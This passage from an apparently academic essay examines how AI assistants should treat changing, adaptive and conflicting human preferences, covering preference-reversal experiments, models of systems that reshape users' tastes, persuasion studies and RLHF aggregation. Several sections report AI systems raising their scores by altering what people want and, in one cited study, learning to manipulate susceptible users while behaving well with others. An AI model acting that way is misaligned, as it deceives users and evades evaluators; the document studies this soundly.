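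An assistant can usually give the warning, which removes much of the conflict. If it tells the man what is in the bottle, it doesn't need to act on a prediction of what he would prefer if he knew. If it tells the bride everything it knows about her sweetheart and she understands it, her actual preference becomes an informed one in Fumagalli's undemanding sense. If she still chooses to marry him, the assistant could object only by appealing to a more idealised version of her, and Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest against such appeals.

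The difficult cases are those in which she won't listen, or can't take in what she hears, and the harm would be permanent. If the machine never interfered, some people would come to serious harm that they would have wanted to avoid. Letting it interfere whenever it is confident would work only if its confidence were justified. A human friend who wrongly hides the invitations spoils one wedding, but if millions of people used the same assistant, one mistake in its picture of what people would want on reflection would affect all of them at once.

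## Preferences that are constructed, adapted or changed by the system

People's preferences often depend on the assistant they use. How it asks a question can affect their answers, and what it shows them over several months can change their tastes. An assistant that tells people what it knows and then leaves the choice to them relies on not having shaped their preferences in these ways.

### Two bets and two questions

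Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets like these:

- The P bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. In the choice task, students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, in the pricing task, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If students ranked the bets the same way in both tasks, they should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

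Their choices predicted their prices very poorly. Students put the higher price on the $ bet in 94% of the cases where they had chosen it, and in 83% of the cases where they had chosen the P bet. Random slips don't explain this. Students chose the P bet about half the time, so if prices had followed the same ranking with a few slips, the P bet should have had the higher price about half the time too, but it did in only 12% of pairs. Indifference doesn't explain it either. Students who chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet rated their preference for the P bet at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), the same as students whose prices agreed with their choices.

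Two further experiments changed the pricing task and the stakes. The last two columns show how often people reversed after choosing each bet.

| Participants | Price they named | Stakes | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

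The 14 people in the third experiment made every decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. They still reversed their preference more than half the time after choosing a P bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people answer the two questions in different ways. Someone naming a price starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the poor odds, but not far enough, whereas someone choosing between bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, students priced the $ bets $3.56 above their average worth and the P bets 7 cents below. The second experiment also supports this explanation, because the size of the possible losses predicted only people's choices, while the ratio between the prizes predicted only their prices. In a later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same pattern among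 patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, partly by paying people according to their decisions. After choosing a P bet, people put the higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time without these payments and 70% of the time with them. According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals persisted in all of Grether and Plott's variations. In 1996, however, Cox and Grether reduced them by having several people trade in a market instead of asking individuals for a price.

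These results show that people don't answer every question from a single ranking, but not that they had no preference beforehand. Perhaps the students preferred the P bet, and pricing is a bad way to find that out. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found some support for this in 1990. In about two-thirds of the reversals they studied, people had overpriced the $ bet by their own standards. For example, someone might ask more than $5 for the bet, yet choose $5 over it. The bets were also close in value, so we can't conclude much from the results about preferences between options as different as a comfortable house and a damp one.

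People may instead construct a preference when they need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick's view that a person assigns weights to her reasons while deciding, rather than finding them: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." Constructing a preference this way isn't a mistake, and the woman choosing between law and the clarinet may have no other way to decide. But if she has no ranking beforehand, whoever picks the question has some control over her answer. An assistant that asks how much each job is worth to her will probably draw her attention to the salary.

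Her answer may also last. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people who had chosen one of two things came to value it more and the other less. This happened mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, so an assistant's question would have the most effect on people whose answers reveal little about what they already preferred.

### The fox and the grapes

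People also come to prefer what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to argue against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so keeping them from him frustrates none of his preferences, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

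Adaptive preferences are preferences that a person has because of what she could or could not have. Elster's example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this change of mind from learning. An animal that had tasted the grapes and found them sour would still refuse them if the vine were lower, whereas the fox would probably want them again. Elster also distinguishes the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. The fox didn't decide to change, and he wouldn't accept the true explanation of why he changed.

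Amartya Sen gave a more serious example of the problem. In a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers near Calcutta described their health as poor or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows in India tended to have especially poor health and nutrition. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and had not thought of this as a wrong or a cause for protest. After they learned about their situation through a government programme, they began to demand clean water and electricity. An assistant that had perfectly satisfied the preferences they stated before the programme would not have provided clean water.

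But adapting to limits can be reasonable. A man who will never be a professional footballer is sensible to stop wanting to become one. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that people can have good reason to act on adaptive preferences when they would endorse them on reflection. Almost everyone's tastes in food, work and friends depend on what was available to them, so rejecting preferences on this ground alone would discredit most of them.

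Discounting adaptive preferences can also be disrespectful. Many disabled people say that their disability doesn't make their lives worse, and others dismiss this as adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes objects that the dismissal is circular, because we have grounds to explain the reports away only if we already believe that the disability is bad. Serene Khader makes a related point about women who accept less than their share, for example by eating after their husbands and sons. Such a woman may be making a sensible bargain given her few options, and may know that it is unfair.

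How a preference arose therefore doesn't settle whether to respect it. Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning suggests asking instead whether the person would keep the preference if she had more options and understood them. An assistant can often find out by offering the option. It could tell the women that the district is prepared to dig a well, and help them get it if they want it. The assistant doesn't have to decide in advance that their contentment is false, though this approach works less well when adaptation has made people reluctant even to consider an offer.

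### Raising the score by changing the person

In the fable, the fox stops wanting the grapes because it can't reach them, though nobody put them out of reach for that purpose. An AI system may have a reason to cause a similar change in people if it controls what they see or can choose and engineers reward it for satisfying them. It can raise its score either by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want to something it can supply more easily.

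Suppose a video service can show Ana a documentary or a clip of people shouting at each other, on each of two evenings. A documentary scores 6 with her now and a clip scores 3. If she watches clips on the first evening, her taste changes, and from then on a clip scores 10 and a documentary 3. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her taste | Documentary, 6 | Documentary, 6 | 12 |
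| Change her taste | Clip, 3 | Clip, 10 | 13 |

The service gets the higher total by first showing Ana something she likes less. With her current preferences, she would score the second plan at 3 + 3 = 6 and the first at 12, so she would object to the second. Once her preferences had changed, she would score two evenings of clips at 20 and be glad of the change.

The incentive depends on how far ahead the service plans. If it considers only one evening, the documentary scores 6 and the clips score 3. Over ten evenings, the clips score 93 and the documentary scores 60. Trial and error over a long enough period can lead the service to choose the clips, just as it finds any other high-scoring plan, even if the service doesn't understand persuasion or intend to change anyone.

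The total also depends on both scores being on the same scale. It adds a 3 from one Ana to a 10 from another, but a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so her two rankings don't show that the second Ana likes clips more than the first likes documentaries. The service gets its common scale from something it can measure, such as minutes watched. If the new taste makes her watch for longer, the service will count her as more satisfied, whether or not she is.

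### Which self should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If engineers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and is content.

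Standard models of reinforcement learning use one reward function to score everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, *θ*, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step, the system takes an action *a* in a state of the world *s*. The action affects both the next state of the world and the next *θ*, with probabilities

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

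Each possible self *θ* has its own reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so different selves can score the same event differently. If one way of behaving is best by the standards of every self the person could become, the system should behave that way. Otherwise the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and designers have to decide which selves' scores count.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone if the probabilities of her future cognitive states differ from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence her if it cannot get the best score without doing so. The paper compares eight standards that designers might use.

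| Standard | Whose scores the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each moment, the self who exists then | It pays to create selves who give high scores |
| Final | The last self, who scores everything | Early objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The first self, who scores everything | It can stop her changing her mind |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
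| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system must leave her development as it would have been | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic | The present self, for the next step only | Tricks that work at once still pay, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged | One self that designers consider correct | Somebody has to pick her |
| Pareto with unambiguous desirability | Every possible self, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

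In Ana's case, the real-time standard favours the clips by 13 to 12 and the final standard favours them by 20 to 12, which shows why both standards are dangerous. Carroll and colleagues study the real-time standard in simple cases with one irreversible change. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the long-run average score is higher after it than it could be without it. They suggest that recommender systems trained over long periods resemble the real-time standard, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Training language models on people's ratings can resemble the final standard, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. These comparisons are loose, and the second seems weaker, since reading one reply seldom changes anyone much.

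Judging everything by the initial self removes the system's incentive to make later selves easier to please, and it would keep Ana on documentaries. But if she had started out with a taste for clips and later grown tired of them, the system would have a reason to lead her back to clips.

The initial standard doesn't even prevent the system from influencing preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can push him into it, but he will hate it once he is a poet. Because his initial preferences rank a life of poetry highest, the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him at it despite his misery. The same thing can happen under the privileged standard, where Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Even if designers knew which self was the right judge,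 the best plan by that self's standards might turn the person into somebody else.

A shorter planning horizon removes some bad incentives and creates others. The myopic standard protects Ana, because the system benefits from her taste only on the second evening. But it encourages clickbait, which scores well at first and later makes people distrust the recommendations. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

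The eighth standard is Carroll and colleagues' own, and it is meant to allow influence that nobody could object to. The assistant may find Alice a cheaper plumber, because both the Alice who wants to be healthy and the Alice who wants a burger would prefer that to having no assistant. It may not order the burger, or refuse to order it, if that would leave either Alice worse off than having no assistant. Carroll and colleagues admit that this often leaves inaction as the only option. The standard is also stricter than it needs to be, because it gives a veto to every self the person could become, including selves who would exist only if the system manipulated her. In another of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The standard might then rule out a harmless newsfeed because the conspiracy theorist would find it dull, even though the system should never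 turn Bob into one.

No formula based only on the scores can avoid these choices. If we replace the shouting in Ana's clips with string quartets, the same scores could describe someone learning to enjoy music, and many people would approve of the plan they objected to before. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. The two cases differ in whether the change was for the better and whether Ana could accept how it happened if she knew. Their examples are tiny and assume that the system knows how people's preferences change, so the results don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that better measurement wouldn't solve it.

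### Choices that change the chooser

People face this problem even when no AI is involved. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses choices such as whether to have a child. On her account, such an experience can teach you what it is like, which you couldn't have learned without it, and can also change what you care about. In her thought experiment, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but that you can't understand until you are one.

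Paul argues that you can't make a choice such as whether to have a child in the usual way, by imagining the outcomes and asking how much you would value each. Before becoming a parent, you don't know what it is like, and afterwards you may value it by different standards. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become.

An AI system might use data on how thousands of similar people felt after a choice to predict how someone will feel. Suppose it predicts a 95% chance that a woman will be glad if she has a child, and a 95% chance that she will be glad if she doesn't. Both predictions can be right, since she would probably come to care about the life she had. They are somewhat useful, especially as information about the 5% chance that she won't be glad, but they don't show which life she should choose. An assistant that treated later satisfaction as proof of a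 good choice could recommend either.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), offers a way to compare such lives. He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and judges each option by a weighted average of what it is worth to them. Applied to Ana, with a weight of *w* on her present self and the rest on her self after the first evening, documentaries score 12, because nothing changes and both selves agree. The clips score

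6*w* + 20(1 − *w*).

They win when *w* is below about 57%. The result depends on the weights, which Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set. He also needs a common scale for the different selves, which he argues is available.

Pettigrew's approach makes good sense for a person planning her own life, but it is much less suitable for a system that can decide which future selves will exist. A woman who learns the clarinet and gives some weight to the preferences of the musician she hopes to become is taking her own future seriously. If a video service turns Ana into someone who loves clips and then counts that new preference as a reason to have done so, it has unfairly influenced the result. So even if Pettigrew is right about how to choose for oneself, a system would also need limits on how it may bring about the selves whose preferences it counts.

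### Evidence that AI systems change people

The best studies of how much AI systems can change what people think and want concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a persuasion strategy increased it by up to 27%. Both increased the effect more than tailoring arguments to the individual did. When the researchers combined the most effective techniques, opinions moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the conversations they followed up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

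Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Someone who supports a policy after learning something true about it has hardly been manipulated, but if the claims are false, their new preference rests on a mistake, like the preference of the man with the bottle of petrol.

Preferences between candidates seem harder to move in some places than in others. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland,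 the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade and people were paying attention to the argument, so the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

A feed algorithm can also change people's opinions. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues but didn't change which party they identified with. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. People had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and they kept following them afterwards. Because an algorithm's effects can last after it is switched off, experiments that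 only switch it off can miss them.

Older evidence is often weaker than it sounds. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users as showing that an algorithm can shift the emotions a population expresses. The experiment did show this, but the largest effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations, which the researchers could detect because the sample was so big.

None of these experiments shows a system changing people because doing so raised its score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) come closest in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The users were language models, and the training rewarded ratings, not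 lasting changes of taste. But the result shows that ordinary training can produce such a strategy without anyone asking for it, and that tests on average users could easily miss it.

### Rules for how preferences may form

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should stop treating changes in people's preferences as a side effect and set limits on how systems may cause them. They call this constructive alignment. On their proposal, a system should still try to improve a person's well-being over time, as best it can estimate it, but only within five constraints:

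1. Inner coherence: it may not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
2. Reflective endorsement: she should not regret the course of events when she looks back on it.
3. Bounded influence: it may change her preferences only so much in total, and only so fast.
4. Epistemic integrity: it should not be expected to increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
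5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

They formulate the third constraint as a budget. At each time *t*, let *Δ*(*t*) be the distance between the preferences she is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under a baseline, such as no system or, for a teaching program, a human tutor. The constraint limits both each *Δ*(*t*) and their sum. This is a useful alternative to forbidding all influence, because a good tutor changes some of a student's preferences.

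Several of the constraints have gaps that a system could exploit. Kanwal and Tran have the person's final self decide whether she endorses what happened, so the Ana who has come to love clips would approve of them, as she did under the final standard. A system could also make Ana's preferences more coherent by persuading her that sleep doesn't matter. This would end her conflict between sleep and videos, and the first constraint doesn't specify which preference should change. The budget for influence compares average preferences, which can hide large changes. If Ana is neutral about a political party and a system is equally likely to make her a fanatic for it or against it, her expected preference doesn't change, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do, would fix this.

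Combining the constraints helps because the limit on influence makes it harder for a system to steer people into approving of it. But the limit depends heavily on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran admit that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. They offer a list of things to measure, which they say reflects moral choices and is not the only possible list. They leave open how to measure preferences, how to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they present no experiments.

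The constraint on factual errors looks the most useful for now. Researchers can already check a chatbot's claims, and the persuasion experiments suggest that chatbots become less accurate when developers optimise them to change minds. The constraint wouldn't stop a system that used only true but one-sided claims, and it wouldn't help with Ana's clips, which may contain no claims at all. For those, a designer could at least avoid rewarding the service for how much she watches next month, and could ask her at noon whether she wants her evenings to turn out this way. Her answer would deserve more weight if she gave it before the service had spent a year shaping her taste.

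## Combining the preferences of many people

Ana and Ben share a bedroom, and their AI assistant controls the lamp. Ana wants the light on until eleven, and Ben wants it off at ten. Even if the assistant has an accurate ranking of the options for each of them, and should try to satisfy both, it still has to pick a time. A company that trains a chatbot on the ratings of thousands of people has the same problem on a larger scale, because the raters disagree and the company usually trains one model for all of them.

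### Adding up utilities

The best-known argument for simply adding people's utilities together comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. As Mongin (1994) states it, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has two premises:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for ranking gambles, and so do the preferences of whoever decides for the group.
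2. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the decider is indifferent too.

It follows that the decider's utility function is a weighted sum of everyone else's, plus a constant:

*U* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*.

Two coin tosses show why. Let Ana's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 to 1. In one toss, heads gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, and tails does the reverse. In the other, heads gives both of them 1 and tails gives both of them 0. Either way, each of them has an even chance of getting 1, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the assistant must be too. Since it values a toss at the average of its outcomes,

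*U*(1, 0) + *U*(0, 1) = *U*(1, 1) + *U*(0, 0).

If we set *U*(0, 0) to zero, satisfying both people is worth as much as satisfying Ana alone plus satisfying Ben alone. Treating them equally adds no value, although someone might well prefer the second toss because it never satisfies only one of them. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post that applies the theorem to a powerful AI, argues that when intuitions about equality conflict with the axioms, we should give up the intuitions. But the theorem shows only that a person who prefers the second toss must reject a premise, not that the premise is more secure than her reason for rejecting it.

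The more immediate problem for the assistant is that the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Ana's utilities could just as well run from 0 to 100, so choosing the weights means deciding how much a step on her scale counts compared with a step on Ben's. Neither person's ranking provides this interpersonal comparison of utility. The two premises above also allow negative weights. Ruling those out requires a stronger premise, such as that the assistant prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

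The obvious fix of putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally can favor people just because they dislike taking risks. In the earlier example, six hours of sleep had utility 0.7 for Ana and 0.9 for a man who needed sleep exactly as much but hated taking risks. If both had slept four hours and a machine using this method could give one of them two more, it would choose him. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this kind of worry "the standard objection". Unless the numbers are connected to well-being, the theorem may not support utilitarianism.

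Amartya Sen made a similar criticism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) reply to it. They start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. If we can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem's sum is a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This helps someone who can already compare how well off different people are, but an assistant that has only people's preferences can't start with such a ranking.

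Perhaps the assistant could avoid these comparisons by using only rankings. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three further conditions. The rule must rank *x* above *y* whenever everyone does, it must compare *x* and *y* using only how people rank those two, and it must not let one person dictate the result. Majority voting, for example, can fail to give a transitive ranking. If three flatmates rank the times for lights out as ten, eleven, midnight; eleven, midnight, ten; and midnight, ten, eleven, then majorities prefer ten over eleven, eleven over midnight, and midnight over ten. A machine that serves many people must therefore break one of Arrow's conditions or use more information than rankings contain.

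### Sixty against forty

Rankings leave out how much people care. Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B, and its users rate the answers as follows. (Assume for now that everyone's ratings are on the same scale.)

| Users | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If users vote, A wins by 60 to 40, even though B has a much higher average. The vote gives a slight preference for A the same weight as a strong preference for B.

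*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little from this, while the low-income students lose information they badly need. The reward model can't take this into account because its input includes the answers but not who rated them. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information "hidden context".

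With enough data on randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. With two answers, this is the same as a majority vote.

Adding a third answer can change which of the first two ranks higher, even if the third is nobody's favorite. Suppose we add an answer C that everyone rates at 0.5. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%, which puts B ahead. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, so this breaks Arrow's condition that the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two.

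In this case the change improves the outcome, but the 60% can reverse it by falsely claiming to like C better than B. B's average then falls to 40% and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Pooled feedback does rank answers by their average utility if people's ratings vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer. This may be roughly true of preferences about phrasing, but it isn't true of the grant, where people's preferences differ by income. In general, if people always choose the answer they rate higher, no method can recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ranking by the average isn't always better, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

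They suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some pairs of answers had been compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to get a chatbot to misbehave. A standard model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. A model that estimated a range, and judged each answer by the bottom of it, did so in 13%, though its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%. A wide range is a useful sign of disagreement, but judging answers by the bottom of the range comes close to giving a veto to whoever likes an answer least.

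### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost when a method relies on comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In the 60–40 example, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.94 to 0.6, or about 1.6.

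They also assume that people make mistakes, which changes the example. Each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with her own ratings, and everyone has the same *β*, which measures how reliably people pick the better option. Suppose people choose the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, which makes *β* about 4.6. The 60% barely care, so they choose A only 61% of the time, while the 40% nearly always choose B. B therefore wins about 63% of all comparisons. A wins only if *β* is above about 16, when people almost never make a serious mistake. Mistakes help here because people make more of them when they care less, so the rate of mistakes carries information about how much people care.

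They don't contain enough. Suppose 19% of users rate one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else rates the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With a *β* of 4.6, every answer wins about half of its comparisons with every other, so the data look like a series of coin tosses. No method could pick out the special answer, though its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08. With cases like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

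(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^−*β*) / (1 − *e*^−*β*).

For a *β* of 4.6, this is about 2.34, so in the worst case users get less than half of the average utility they could have had. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this bound. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. The table compares it with RLHF when *β* is 4.6.

| Method | Worst-case distortion if training can change the model freely | Worst-case distortion if the model must stay close to the original |
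|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | Above 2.34, at most about 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with *β*, and has no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

The last column matters because companies usually keep the trained model close to the original. Suppose people mostly compare two answers with a third, very popular one that the original model almost never gives. RLHF scores the two answers by how often people prefer each to the popular one. But the trained model can't give the popular answer often either, so it has to choose between the other two. If a few people love one of them, it can get the higher score even though nearly everyone else finds it worthless.

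These worst cases don't show that RLHF does badly on ordinary questions. They also assume that everyone has the same *β* and the same scale of utility. We can't confirm this from people's choices, which reveal only *β* multiplied by the difference in utility. This assumption supplies the interpersonal comparison that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

A company can avoid some of the conflict by giving different people different answers. If it gives A to the 60% and B to the 40%, the average rating is 1, which is higher than with any single answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study systems that are given each user's groups. Groups can overlap, which makes the problem harder, since someone who is both a nurse and a student still gets only one answer. Their method eventually guarantees every group the same bound as Nash learning,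 measured against the best single mixture of answers for that group. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

This works well for coffee and for a chatbot's tone, but not for the lamp, because Ana and Ben can't have different light in the same room. It helps low-income students only if the system can identify them.

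### Asking how much people care

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that companies should ask people how much better one answer is than another. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error in the answer to one prompt, and another improves the style of the answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but if fixing the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first is far better.

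They prove that no method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Two developers might agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method would choose the same model for both, and that model could be wrong for one of them. The theorem is about a single developer's preferences, but the same reasoning applies to combining many people's preferences if we replace the prompts with people. The 60–40 vote would look the same if the 60% cared a great deal and the 40% hardly at all.

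To collect better data, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They gathered over 25,000 of these judgements, which participants said took about 6–10% longer than simple choices. In a small experiment, people also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the two differed on only three prompts. Training on these amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% when training on choices alone.

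In more realistic training, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 52% and 51% of the time. The method based on payments did better when the researchers gave more weight to answers that people would pay more for (57% against 53%) and worse when the answers differed only in style (56% against 67%). This is what one would hope for, though the improvements are modest.

The payments were hypothetical, and money is a poor scale for comparing people. A rich student might offer $50 for better wording while a poor one offers $5 for information about grants. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each person's amounts by how much those amounts vary. This reduces the effect of wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. If the 60% felt mildly about every question and the 40% felt strongly, this adjustment would treat both groups as caring equally,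 and A would win again.

Asking people how much they care can show that Ana cares more about one answer than another, but not that she cares more than Ben does. Most people would still readily say that a poor student's chance of going to college matters more than a rich student's mild boredom. They would reach that judgement by considering what each student stands to lose, information that a set of preferences doesn't contain.

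### What people ask of an assistant

The PRISM survey gives some idea of how much people disagree about AI. It asked 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries to write a few sentences instructing an AI model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of people, and each of the other values was mentioned by fewer than a quarter.

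That second figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. Someone who asks for accuracy and doesn't mention politeness probably doesn't want a rude assistant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that people may leave out things they take for granted. Better evidence comes from people who raised the same subject and asked for opposite things.

| Subject | Mentioned by | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
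|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that seems human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Limits on harmful content | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |
| AI that tries to influence users | 19% | 4% | 2% | 94% |

People also meant different things by the same words. Some wanted a truthful assistant to rely on experts and reputable sources. Others wanted it to present all sides and let them decide, or to tell them unpopular truths that they thought others were censoring. A reward model that gave one score for truthfulness would have to favour some of these people over others. Many requests had conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless asked, and people can't express these conditions by choosing between two answers.

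The figures are approximate, because two people who independently sorted a sample of the replies agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49) and the survey had limited coverage of poorer countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that current training must be failing to identify what people want, because well-funded models still make factual errors. This doesn't follow, since a company can know that its users want accurate answers without knowing how to produce them.

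Better evidence comes from 50 conversations between participants and chatbots. Nine of the twelve answers that made factual claims contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who sincerely ask for the truth can train a model to be less accurate by choosing answers with more errors.

Personal settings could resolve much of the disagreement about whether AI should seem human. They work less well for limits on harmful content, because a person who turns the limits off may not be the one who gets hurt.

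### Malice, envy and kindness

So far, every preference has counted. But suppose Ben sleeps well with the light on, and wants it off because he enjoys annoying Ana. Harsanyi thought that morality should satisfy people's preferences, but in a 1977 essay he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that we care about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Ben doesn't require anyone to help him hurt Ana. On this view, Ben is still a member of the moral community, and only the hostile part of his personality is excluded.

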